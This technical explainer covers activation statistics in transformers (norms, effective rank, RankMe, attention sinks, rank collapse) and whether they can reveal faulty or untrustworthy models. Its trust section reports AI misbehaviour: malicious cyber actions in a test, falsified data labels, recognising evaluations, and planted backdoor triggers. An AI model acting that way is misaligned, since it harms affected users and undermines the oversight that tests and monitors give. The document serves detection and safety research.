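# Detecting unhealthy or untrustworthy neural networks from their activation statistics

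## What a network's activations are and what can go wrong with them

A neural network calculates its output using two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed. The network computes new activations for each input from the weights and that input. Activation statistics summarise properties of the activations, such as how large they are, how much they vary, and how many independent directions they occupy. Engineers use these statistics to work out why a training run is failing. Researchers have also asked whether they could expose faults that a finished model does not show in ordinary use, such as a behaviour that somebody planted in it.

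Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models.

### One token through a transformer

As an example, we can follow the word "bank" in the text "The river bank flooded". Details vary between models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in Meta's Llama models, which later open models such as Qwen and Mistral largely follow.

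A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a row in an embedding table, and the row is a vector, or list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 2 7B, a fairly small model). This vector is the token's initial hidden state, so "bank" starts with the same vector whether the text is about rivers or money.

The hidden state then goes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and so 64 blocks. A block does not replace the hidden state. It computes an update and adds it on:

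$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{norm}(h_i))$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state that enters block $i$, and $F_i$ is the block's calculation. The running sum is called the residual stream. Whatever a block adds stays in the stream for all later blocks unless one of them subtracts it.

The "norm" in the formula is normalisation. It divides the vector by its length and multiplies the result by the square root of the number of entries, so every block receives vectors of the same length. For example, hidden states of (3, 4) and (30, 40) both reach the block as roughly (0.85, 1.13). A block therefore responds to a hidden state's direction and not its length. This matters for several common statistics, which measure length.

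Attention is the only step at which information moves between tokens. An attention block has many parallel heads. Each head multiplies every token's normalised vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", a head takes the dot product of the query for "bank" with the key of each token up to and including "bank" (a mask removes the later ones), then divides by the square root of the head's dimension to get a score for each token. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to one. If "river" scores 2, "bank" 1 and "The" 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is the weighted average of the three tokens' values, so it comes mostly from "river". The block joins the outputs of all its heads, multiplies them by one more matrix and adds the result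 to the residual stream.

The feed-forward block processes each token separately. Two different matrices each expand the normalised vector to three or four times its width. The block applies a nonlinear function to one of the expanded vectors, multiplies the result by the other entry by entry, and uses a third matrix to shrink the product back to the original width.

After the final block, another normalisation and another matrix turn the hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, averaged over the text. For a single token, the loss is about 0.7 at a probability of one half and about 4.6 at one in a hundred.

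The computation described so far is the forward pass. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) distinguishes it from training and generation, which have their own timescales. Training changes the weights a little at each step. Generation appends a sampled token to the text and runs the whole forward pass again without changing the weights. Activations belong to the forward pass, but they can be tracked over training by running the same inputs, called a probe set, through successive checkpoints (saved copies of the weights).

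### The shape of a cloud of points

Llama 2 7B produces about 131 million numbers in its residual stream for a text of 1,000 tokens, counting one hidden state per token per block. These numbers have to be summarized, and many of the useful summaries are geometric.

A representation matrix is a table whose rows are the hidden states of many tokens at one layer. Each row is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, so the matrix is a cloud of points, which might be round, flat, or long and thin like a needle. Singular values measure this shape. The first belongs to the direction along which the cloud extends furthest, the second to the direction at right angles to it along which the cloud extends next furthest, and so on for the remaining directions. Each singular value is the square root of the sum of the points' squared coordinates along its direction. For example, four points in a plane,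 at 3 and −3 on one axis and at 1 and −1 on the other, have singular values of about 4.2 and 1.4. A needle-shaped cloud has one large singular value and many tiny ones.

Singular values measure how far the points extend from the origin, not from their mean, so even a tight cluster far from the origin has one dominant singular value unless one subtracts the mean first. Effective rank and similar measures reduce the singular values to a single number, roughly the number of directions that matter.

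### Five patterns

In rank collapse, all token representations at a layer point in nearly the same direction, so the next block receives almost the same input for "river" as for "flooded". A massive activation is an entry in a hidden state that is hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. These entries appear on a few tokens and in a few channels (fixed positions in the vector). An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning.

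A loss spike is a sudden jump in training loss, which may or may not come back down. The spike is in the loss, not the activations, but people monitor activations for warning signs. In representation collapse, the features a network computes for different inputs become less varied, so two unlike documents or photographs get nearly the same features. The collapse can be partial, and it is not limited to networks that process text.

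### Three things "unhealthy" can mean

"Something is wrong with this model" can be a claim about the model's activations, its performance or whether it should be trusted. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, so a model that shows one of the five patterns does not necessarily perform worse or deserve less trust. The activations may be degenerate, with vectors that are nearly identical or one entry that is much larger than the rest. The model may perform worse, with a higher loss or lower scores on tasks. Or it may be untrustworthy because it does things that its developers or users would object to, perhaps only on rare inputs.

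A network can have unusual activations and still perform well. Sun and colleagues find massive activations and attention sinks in Llama and Qwen models that work well. They also find that suitable design choices can suppress either one without making a model worse at predicting text, so good performance does not require them.

A network can also perform well but be untrustworthy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduces the most capable model the company had broadly deployed by then. It also reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which gave the model simulated cybersecurity tasks. When the rules didn't mention internet access, the model took malicious actions, such as attacking outside open-source projects, in 60 of 499 samples. A loss curve or capability score would not have revealed this behavior. Conversely, clumsy fine-tuning (further training on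 a narrower set of data) can make a model worse at arithmetic without making it more dangerous.

A fall in effective rank describes only a change in the activations. Relating it to performance requires a set of models in which both have been measured. To draw conclusions about trust, we need models already shown by other means to be untrustworthy, as well as sound models with a comparable training history. Without the sound models, the statistic's false positive rate cannot be estimated.

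### Whole models, single inputs and particular concepts

Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in a customer-service model, so that it misbehaves whenever a request contains a certain odd phrase. Input-level detection checks whether the model is handling a particular input abnormally. It can do this by monitoring the model in use and flagging any request whose activations stand out from those of thousands of ordinary requests. Model-level detection checks whether the model is faulty at all, ideally before release and probably without knowing the phrase. Often the only comparison available is with a reference model, which is another model that people assume to be sound.

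Success at the input level does not carry over to the model level, partly for a statistical reason. An input-level experiment can draw thousands of examples from a single model, but a model-level experiment gets only one example per model. A study of ten clean and ten backdoored models therefore has twenty data points, however many prompts it uses.

Methods also differ in how much prior knowledge they require. Generic statistics, such as norms (the lengths of vectors), ranks and entropies (measures of how evenly something is spread), can be computed without knowing what the model represents. Finding a concept direction, meaning a direction in activation space that represents a particular concept, requires labelled examples. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns which weighted sum of activations best separates two groups of inputs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language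 Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models examined, a probe on the residual stream at the model's best layer separated evaluation prompts from deployment (real-use) prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A probe at an arbitrary layer could do worse.

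This kind of probe gives evidence about a specific property, but only if someone thought to collect examples of it. A generic statistic doesn't require anyone to choose a property in advance, but an unusual value doesn't show what is unusual about the model or whether it matters.

### Why test before looking at behaviour

Developers usually judge a model by giving it tasks and grading what it does. They base release decisions largely on these tests, which are slow. One example is in the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks. Testing this single area of risk took eighteen days, from receiving access on 26 October to delivering the final report on 13 November. During that time, the testers found that an early variant with some safeguards switched off rarely refused one set of harmful requests. OpenAI then supplied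 an updated variant that refused them all, so the earlier result described a variant that OpenAI had already replaced.

Testing for rare behaviour takes even more compute. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, according to OpenAI. At that rate, 100 runs would include no falsification about 84% of the time. A training run can leave hundreds of checkpoints, too many to test 10,000 times each. Running a modest probe set through every checkpoint takes far less compute.

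Backdoors are hard to find by testing because there are so many possible triggers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>15</sup> three-token triggers, and a tester who does not try the right one sees a well-behaved model. An activation test helps only if the backdoor affects the model's activations on ordinary inputs, which it might not.

The most recent reason is that models increasingly show signs of telling a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, points out that safety benchmarks rest on the assumption that a model's behaviour in tests represents its behaviour in real use. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was under test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked twelve models to sort transcripts, from a suite of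 746, into evaluations and real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The benchmark does not measure how often models raise the question without being asked and act on the answer.

In 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) mentioned, without being asked, that this might be an evaluation, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure rose to 50.6%. Because the model showed so much awareness and Apollo had only three days for the work, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, seems to have shown more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the highlights of OpenAI's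 *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Behavioural testing still has some value. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its own past coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. After excluding every task in which either model voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, OpenAI still counted about 57% fewer serious flags for the newer model. This is decent evidence of a real improvement if models usually voice their suspicions, but they may not. Li and colleagues treat what models write down as a lower bound on how often they recognise evaluations, since a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

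OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating to reading the chain of thought. Activations depend on the input, and a probe set is a collection of test-like inputs, so a model that processes tests differently will also have different activations on the probe set. Activations may still be useful because training usually rewards a model for its outputs and does not directly constrain the norm or rank of its hidden states. A model could therefore learn to behave well under test while its internal statistics still differed from those of a sound model, though this is not guaranteed.

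## Choosing what to record and computing the statistics

Computing an effective rank requires choosing which inputs to run, which layer to read and how to process the hidden states before applying the formula. These choices can change the result greatly. In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) measured an effective rank of 1.06 out of a possible 1,024 at a middle layer of an unmodified Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model. Rescaling every hidden state to the same length raised it to 309.

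### Inputs, layers and tokens

Wang's probe set consists of 256 texts that appear in none of the training data. Wang tokenises them once, so every checkpoint processes the same tokens. One measurement takes about seven seconds on a single GPU. The result describes the model only on inputs like those in the probe set, so a set of English instructions gives little information about how the model processes code.

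The choice of layer matters because the statistics vary a lot with depth. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) tracks matrix-based entropy, the logarithm of a count of directions, across the layers of two models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it starts high at the first layer, drops sharply, then rises to a peak around layer 27. In Qwen3-4B, it also goes from high to low to high, peaking at layer 28. One forward pass computes every layer, so it makes sense to record several. The last layer needs some care because, for Qwen3, the Transformers software library returns the last hidden state after the model's final normalisation, but takes the earlier ones directly from the residual stream.

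The next choice is which tokens become rows of the representation matrix. Padding tokens, which only fill short texts up to a common length, should be left out. Wang keeps all the others. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the last token of each text. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) computes two entropies. The first is computed over the tokens within a single prompt and measures how much they differ from each other. The second is computed over many prompts, with each prompt's tokens averaged into one row, and measures how much the prompts differ.

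The choice of which tokens to record can reverse a conclusion. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) took the last token of many sentences in Llama 3 and found that dimensionality rises towards the middle layers and then falls. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) used all the tokens of each prompt in Llama 3 8B and found very low entropy in the middle layers. The two analyses differ in more than one way, but a likely reason for the disagreement is that only the second included the first token, whose hidden state often has a very large norm.

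### Centring, rescaling and rounding

Centring subtracts the average hidden state, which tends to be large in language models, and so removes the dominant direction that this average creates. But if the fault is that all the tokens have become nearly identical, centring removes the evidence. It can also reverse a trend. In one kind of damaged fine-tuning, Wang found that RankMe fell in all three runs with centring but rose in two of the three without it. It seems safest to compute both versions and report which is which.

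Per-token normalisation divides each hidden state by its length or by the root mean square of its entries. Both options give the same ranks and cosines. The argument for normalising is that each block normalises its input anyway. Normalising removes all information about length, so one should record the norms separately. Wang advises against also dividing each channel by its standard deviation, because differences between channels are part of what the statistics are meant to measure.

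Rounding is a less obvious problem. Models often compute in bfloat16, a number format with eight significant binary digits. A running total of ones stops at 256 because the format cannot represent 257, so a sum over thousands of tokens would be very inaccurate. Wang therefore takes the activations in bfloat16 but adds them up in 64-bit precision.

### How many samples

A cloud of *N* points cannot extend in more than *N* directions, so too few samples make any count of directions too low. Chun and colleagues worked out the size of the error for the participation ratio, one of the counts defined below. With *P* inputs, *Q* recorded channels and a true dimensionality of *D*, the average over random samples is roughly

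$$\frac{1}{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{D}$$

This assumes centred data, rows and columns of about equal length, and large values of *P*, *Q* and *D*. The 1/*Q* term accounts for brain recordings that capture only some of the neurons. We can ignore it for a language model, where every channel is available. If the true dimensionality is 200, the measured dimensionality is about 67 with 100 inputs, 167 with 1,000 and 196 with 10,000. Enlarging the probe set halfway through a training run would therefore raise the measured dimensionality even if the model had not changed.

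The error comes from terms in the sums that pair an input with itself. Chun and colleagues correct it by averaging only over terms that pair different inputs. They tested the correction in Llama 3 on 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far too low, although it kept the same overall profile across layers. The corrected estimate barely depended on the number of sentences.

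A large, fixed sample may be enough to compare checkpoints of one model. Wang uses about 31,000 tokens from 256 texts for 1,024 channels. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022), which introduced that statistic for image networks trained without labels, uses 25,600 samples. Because tokens from the same text share a context, Wang's tokens carry less independent information than the same number of tokens from separate texts would.

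### Lengths, angles and directions

Let $x_i$ be the hidden state in row $i$ of a matrix $X$ with $N$ rows and $d$ channels, after whatever centring and rescaling one has chosen. The token norm is the length of a row, and the ratio of largest to median activation compares single entries:

$$\|x_i\| = \sqrt{\sum_{j} x_{ij}^2} \qquad\qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{\max_{i,j} |x_{ij}|}{\operatorname{median}_{i,j} |x_{ij}|}$$

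Mean pairwise cosine similarity averages the cosine of the angle between every two different tokens:

$$s = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}$$

The mean cosine $s$ is 1 if all the tokens point the same way and 0 if they are all at right angles. It can be computed without going through every pair, as $s = (N\|\bar{u}\|^2 - 1)/(N-1)$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average of the $N$ tokens after scaling each to length 1. Wang points out that the mean cosine and the total variance are therefore the same measurement once the tokens have equal length. Reporting both provides only one piece of evidence. An average can also hide a small group of identical tokens, so *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) also tracks the 95th percentile and the spread of the cosines.

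The remaining statistics of $X$ use only its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$. When the data are centred, the squared singular values are proportional to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\Big), \qquad q_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

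$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\big(\sum_k \sigma_k^2\big)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^4}$$

If *m* singular values are equal and the rest are zero, all three give *m*. Otherwise the participation ratio is the lowest and RankMe the highest, because squaring gives the large singular values more weight. Garrido and colleagues add a tiny constant to each $p_k$ for numerical stability.

Matrix-based entropy is $H = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$, the logarithm of the effective rank of the same matrix. The effective rank is $e^H$ with natural logarithms and $2^H$ with entropy in bits. Papers often compute the entropy without centring. Skean and colleagues define a family of such entropies, one of which is the logarithm of the participation ratio.

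The differences between these counts can reveal weak directions. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, widened the feed-forward blocks of a Llama-style model with 130 million parameters. The entropy-based rank grew roughly in proportion to the width, but the participation ratio grew only as the width to the power of about 0.6, so doubling the width raised it by about half. The extra width had mostly added weak directions, which barely affect the participation ratio.

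Papers use these names inconsistently, so readers should check the formula before comparing numbers from two papers. Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* (2007) gave that name to the formula with unsquared singular values, which Garrido and colleagues later called RankMe. Li, Agrawal and colleagues report a "RankMe" computed from covariance eigenvalues, which is an effective rank in the terms used here. Skean and colleagues state that Roy and Vetterli's effective rank never exceeds $e^H$, but when Roy and Vetterli's formula is applied to the hidden states themselves, the result never falls below $e^H$.

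### Attention

For one head and a text of $T$ tokens, let $A_{ij}$ be the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. Attention entropy measures how evenly each token spreads its attention, averaged over the text:

$$H_{\text{att}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \Big(-\sum_{j \leq i} A_{ij} \log A_{ij}\Big)$$

The weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 in the "river bank" example contribute an entropy of about 0.83, compared with 1.10 for three equal weights. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call this measure the mixing score. They note that its main weakness is that a head gets a low score whether it always attends to the first token or always attends to the previous token, which is a very different and often useful pattern.

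The sink rate counts heads that favour one particular token. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, average the attention that token $k$ receives from itself and all later tokens, and count the heads in which this average exceeds a threshold:

$$a_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{ik} \qquad\qquad \text{sink rate} = \text{share of heads with } a_k > 0.3$$

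Usually $k$ is 1. Gu and colleagues write that there is "no principal way to find an optimal threshold". They chose 0.3 because it is strict without being very sensitive to text length. Some sensitivity remains, so they fix the length, for instance at 64 tokens. Very short texts are useless here because the first token can attend only to itself, the second can attend to two tokens, and so on. In a nine-token text, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token an average of 0.31, which is above the threshold, so the head counts as having a sink. At 64 tokens, the same head gives the first token an average of 0.07.

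The content of the text can matter as much as its length. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues measured a sink rate of 99% on natural text, 91% on random tokens and 0% on a single repeated token. In the repeated text, every position has the same hidden state as the first, so every token has the massive activation and no single token attracts the attention.

The sink may also be at a token other than the first. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that in the image generator SD3, the first token received the most attention less than 0.1% of the time, so a first-token sink rate would have missed nearly all of the sinks. One can instead search for the sink's position, or measure how unevenly attention is distributed over all the tokens that receive it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured this unevenness and found a head in Pythia 410M, a small research model, with a sink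 at a token other than the first. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the threshold by averaging the first token's score over all the heads in a layer, although a few strong sinks and many weak ones can give the same average.

### A worked example with 100 tokens

Suppose an uncentred matrix has 100 token vectors as its rows, all at right angles to each other. Ninety-nine have length 1 and one has length 100. Because the vectors are at right angles, the matrix's singular values are their lengths, so one is 100 and the other 99 are 1.

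For the effective rank we square these, which gives 10,000 and 99 ones, a total of 10,099. The large token's share is 10,000/10,099, or about 0.990, and each of the others has about 0.0001. The entropy is

$$0.990 \times \log\frac{10{,}099}{10{,}000} + 99 \times \frac{1}{10{,}099} \times \log 10{,}099 \approx 0.010 + 0.090 = 0.100$$

and $e^{0.100}$ is about 1.1. The participation ratio is even lower, at 1.02.

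For RankMe we leave the singular values unsquared. They sum to 199, so the large token's share is 100/199, or about 0.503, and each of the others has about 0.005. The entropy is 0.346 + 2.633 = 2.979, and RankMe is about 19.7. If we scale every token to length 1, all the singular values become equal, and the effective rank, the participation ratio and RankMe are all exactly 100.

The rescaling did not change the other 99 tokens. They were at right angles to each other before and after it, and the mean pairwise cosine stayed at 0. Centring without rescaling would not have helped much, since it leaves the effective rank at about 1.1 and moves RankMe only to 19.5.

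A different set of 100 tokens produces almost the same singular values. Each token is the sum of one shared vector of length 10 and its own private vector of length 1, with all these vectors at right angles. The squared singular values are 10,001 and 99 ones, so the effective rank is again about 1.1 and RankMe about 19.7. Unlike in the first set, the tokens are nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.99 between any two. Rescaling makes no difference because they already have the same length, while centring raises the effective rank to 99 by removing the shared vector. An uncentred effective rank of 1.1 can therefore come from either one giant token among 99 varied ones or 100 near-copies, and the mean cosine distinguishes the two cases.

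### Why one large token forces the entropy down

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the example is an instance of a general rule. Call the large token $x_0$ and the angle between it and token $i$ $\theta_i$. Let $M = \|x_0\|^2$, and let $R$ be the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens. The alignment term $\alpha$ measures how far the others point along the same line as $x_0$, from 0 (all at right angles to it) to 1:

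$$\alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \neq 0} \|x_i\|^2 \cos^2\theta_i \qquad\qquad \sigma_1^2 \geq M + \alpha R$$

The proof uses the fact that the square of the largest singular value is the largest sum of the tokens' squared coordinates along any single direction. Along the direction of $x_0$, that token contributes $M$ and the others together contribute $\alpha R$, so the square of the largest singular value is at least $M + \alpha R$.

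The sum of all the squared singular values is $M + R$. With the norm ratio $c = M/R$, the first direction's share of this sum is therefore at least $p = (c+\alpha)/(c+1)$. The entropy is highest if the remaining share is spread evenly over the other $r-1$ directions, where $r$ is the rank of the matrix. This gives an upper limit (for $p$ of at least $1/r$, which any massive activation easily satisfies):

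$$H \leq -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p) + (1-p)\log(r-1)$$

In the example, $M$ is 10,000, $R$ is 99 and $\alpha$ is 0, so $c$ is about 101 and $p$ is about 0.990. The limit is 0.100, exactly the entropy we calculated, because the other 99 directions share the remainder evenly. A longer text weakens the effect because $c$ compares one token with the sum of all the others. With 1,000 ordinary tokens instead of 99, $c$ falls to 10 and the limit on the effective rank rises to 2.5.

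Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested this on real models by running 7,500 school mathematics problems through six models of 410 million to 8 billion parameters. In the layers where the first token's norm shot up, typically by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, the entropy dropped and the sink rate rose towards 1. The correlation between layer-to-layer changes in norm and in entropy was −0.9, while for norm and sink rate it was 0.58. They saw the same pattern in three models of 70 to 120 billion parameters, but tested those on only one prompt. In Pythia 410M, the limit on the entropy was almost equal to the measured value throughout the middle layers. In Gemma 7B, the norm ratio became high because the other tokens' norms shrank while the first token's stayed large, which is a reason to record ratios as well as absolute norms.

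The paper also reports an experiment on Llama 3 8B that removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token, the source of that model's massive activation. The first token's norm then stayed within a factor of two of the others'. The entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink rate fell from 0.85–1 to 0. This is good evidence that the massive activation causes both the low entropy and the sinks in this model. However, the theorem covers only the entropy, and the paper mentions models in which sinks persisted after the entropy had recovered.

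The units leave some doubt about how much variety returned. If the value is 0.5 bits, the effective rank is only 1.4, so one direction would still dominate after the intervention. But the paper labels similar plots "normalised entropy", which usually means a fraction of the maximum. In that case, the effective rank would be the square root of the maximum rank, a much larger recovery.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the low entropy as the model compressing information in its middle layers. The theorem does not imply compression, since the 99 ordinary tokens in the example lost no information. A simple check is to drop the first token, or rescale all the tokens to the same length, and compute the entropy again. If the entropy rises back to a normal level, the low value came from one token's length.

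### What each statistic responds to

| Statistic | Responds to | What can fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Token norm | Length of each hidden state | Changes in length that the next normalisation removes |
| Largest-to-median ratio | Single extreme entries | A shrinking median, which raises the ratio even if the largest entry is unchanged |
| Mean pairwise cosine | A direction that most tokens share | A large average hidden state in a sound model; a small group of identical tokens lost in the average |
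| Participation ratio | The few strongest directions | One very long token; too few samples |
| Effective rank | How evenly variance is spread over directions | One very long token; a large average hidden state, if uncentred; too few samples |
| RankMe | The same, with more weight on weak directions | Noise spread over many weak directions; papers that use the name for effective rank |
| Matrix-based entropy | The logarithm of effective rank | Everything that fools effective rank; confusion between bits, natural units and fractions of the maximum |
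| Attention entropy | How widely a head spreads its attention | Useful heads that attend to one nearby token; changes in text length |
| Sink rate | Share of heads that favour one chosen token | Short or repetitive texts; a sink at another position; heads close to the threshold |

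## Testing for rank collapse

Rank collapse occurs when all the tokens' hidden states point in nearly the same direction. The model then can't base its predictions on which words appear where. Most of the theory concerns simplified or untrained networks, and only part of it applies to a working model.

### Why repeated attention makes tokens alike

An attention head gives each token a weighted average of the tokens' values, and averaging makes vectors more alike. Suppose a text has two tokens with hidden states $a$ and $b$, and each gives an attention weight of 0.75 to itself and 0.25 to the other. If we leave out everything except the averaging, one layer gives

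$$a' = 0.75a + 0.25b \qquad b' = 0.25a + 0.75b \qquad a' - b' = 0.5\,(a - b)$$

The mean of the two tokens stays the same while their difference halves. After ten layers the difference is 1/1,024 of what it was.

Transformers also have skip connections, which add the old hidden state to each block's output. The first token then becomes $1.75a + 0.25b$ and the second $0.25a + 1.75b$. The difference grows by a factor of 1.5, but the mean doubles. The next block normalises its input, so only the difference relative to the mean matters. This shrinks to only 0.75 of its previous value at each layer, and to about 0.056 of its starting value after ten layers. Two tokens that started at right angles with equal lengths would then have a cosine of 0.994.

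The example leaves out the value matrix, which can reverse the result. Suppose this matrix multiplies every vector by −0.5. With the skip connection, each layer then multiplies the mean by 0.5 and the difference by 0.75, so the tokens move apart relative to their mean. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, analysed the general case, with a skip connection and the same attention pattern and weights at every layer, and proved that tokens can converge to a single vector but do not have to. The outcome depends on the eigenvalues of the combined value and output matrices, which are the factors by which the combined matrix scales certain directions.

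Without a skip connection but with the mask that language models use, the first of the two tokens never changes and the second moves a quarter of the way towards it at each layer. According to the review *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), pure attention always makes all tokens converge if all the others can attend to one particular token, directly or through intermediate tokens. Restricting attention to nearby tokens slows the convergence but does not prevent it. Trained heads can also slow it by putting most of their weight on an attention sink.

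### The 2021 theorem and its conditions

The best-known result is from Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*. Their theorem is about a network of $L$ attention layers with $H$ heads each, and no skip connections or feed-forward blocks. For a representation matrix $X$, the residual $\mathrm{res}(X)$ is what remains after subtracting from every row the one vector that fits all the rows best. It is zero when all the tokens are identical. The theorem states that

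$$\|\mathrm{res}(X^{L})\| \leq c^{\,(3^L-1)/2}\; \|\mathrm{res}(X^{0})\|^{\,3^L}, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}$$

Here $X^0$ is the input, $X^L$ is the output, and $d_{qk}$ is the number of entries in a query or key. The size $\|\cdot\|$ of a matrix is the square root of the product of its largest row sum and its largest column sum, where both sums are taken over the absolute values of the entries. The constant $\beta$ is an upper limit on the size of the weights in every head.

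For a single layer, the formula means that a residual of $r$ becomes at most $cr^3$. With $c = 1$ and a starting residual of 0.5, the limits after one, two and three layers are 0.125, 0.002 and 0.000000007. If the residual halved at each layer, as in the two-token example, it would take 26 layers to reach 0.000000007.

The convergence speeds up because attention weights depend on the tokens. As two tokens become more alike, their scores do too, so weights of 0.75 and 0.25 move towards 0.5 and 0.5. If the weights were equal, a single layer would make the tokens identical.

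Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, measured the residual in untrained attention-only image networks. As a fraction of the whole matrix, it was 0.49 with one layer, 0.077 with two, 0.0008 with three and 0.000002 with four. It then stayed flat up to twelve layers, probably because of rounding. They also trained networks without skip connections to classify small photographs into ten categories. Accuracy was 64% with two layers, 49% with eight and 10% with twelve, which is no better than guessing.

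Real transformers break three of the theorem's conditions:

- **No skip connections.** With skip connections, the output is a sum over many paths through the network, including one that bypasses every layer and preserves the original differences. Dong and colleagues prove that there are infinitely many settings of the weights for which the residual never shrinks. This doesn't guarantee that a particular network has such weights.
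- **No feed-forward blocks.** A feed-forward block can stretch the distance between two tokens. The theorem still holds with these blocks, but $c$ is multiplied by the largest possible stretch, so the limit can be much looser.
- **Small weights and similar inputs.** The limit falls to zero only if $cr^2$ is below 1 at the start, and nothing in ordinary training ensures this. The condition seems to be stricter than necessary, since Dong and colleagues saw collapse well outside it.

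Three pretrained language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, collapsed rapidly when their skip connections were removed, even with the feed-forward blocks in place. The test used 32 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens each. Removing the skip connections also gave the feed-forward blocks inputs unlike those in training, so the test probably understates how much these blocks help.

Exact rank is a poor measure of collapse. The two tokens in the example have a rank of 2 at every layer, including the tenth, where they are practically the same. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) argues that skip connections generally prevent collapse, because adding an update to a matrix almost always preserves or raises its rank, but this is only true of exact rank.

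### What collapse does to an untrained network

Training may be unable to fix a network that starts out collapsed. If all the tokens are identical, their values are identical too, and a weighted average of identical vectors is the same whatever the attention weights. Changing the queries or keys then has no effect on the output, so their gradients (which determine how training changes each parameter) are zero.

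Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, proved this for networks at initialisation, before any training. They assume that attention is uniform, with every token giving equal weight to every other. For $n$ tokens with random entries and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two, the expected squared derivatives of the attention output scale as

$$\text{queries and keys: } (1-\rho)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{values: } 1 + \rho(n-1)$$

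At a correlation of 0.9, the figure for queries and keys is 1% of what it would be for uncorrelated tokens. With 100 tokens, the figure for values is about 90 times what it would be for uncorrelated tokens. So the value weights keep learning while the query and key weights, which decide where attention goes, hardly change.

Noci and colleagues also showed why ordinary skip connections are not enough in very deep networks. Suppose each block's update is multiplied by a number $\alpha$ before joining the residual stream. Under uniform attention, every token receives the same update, so the differences between tokens stay as they are while the mean grows. With random value weights, the update is on average at right angles to the existing mean, which makes the squared length of the mean grow by a factor of $1+\alpha^2$. (In their model, the feed-forward blocks scale the mean and the differences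 equally.)

Over $L$ layers, the squared differences therefore shrink relative to the squared mean by a factor of $(1+\alpha^2)^L$. With $\alpha = 1$, this factor is 4,096 for twelve layers and about 10<sup>30</sup> for a hundred. With $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{L}$, it is 2.6 for twelve layers and 2.7 for a hundred, and it never exceeds $e$, so scaling the updates this way prevents collapse at any depth.

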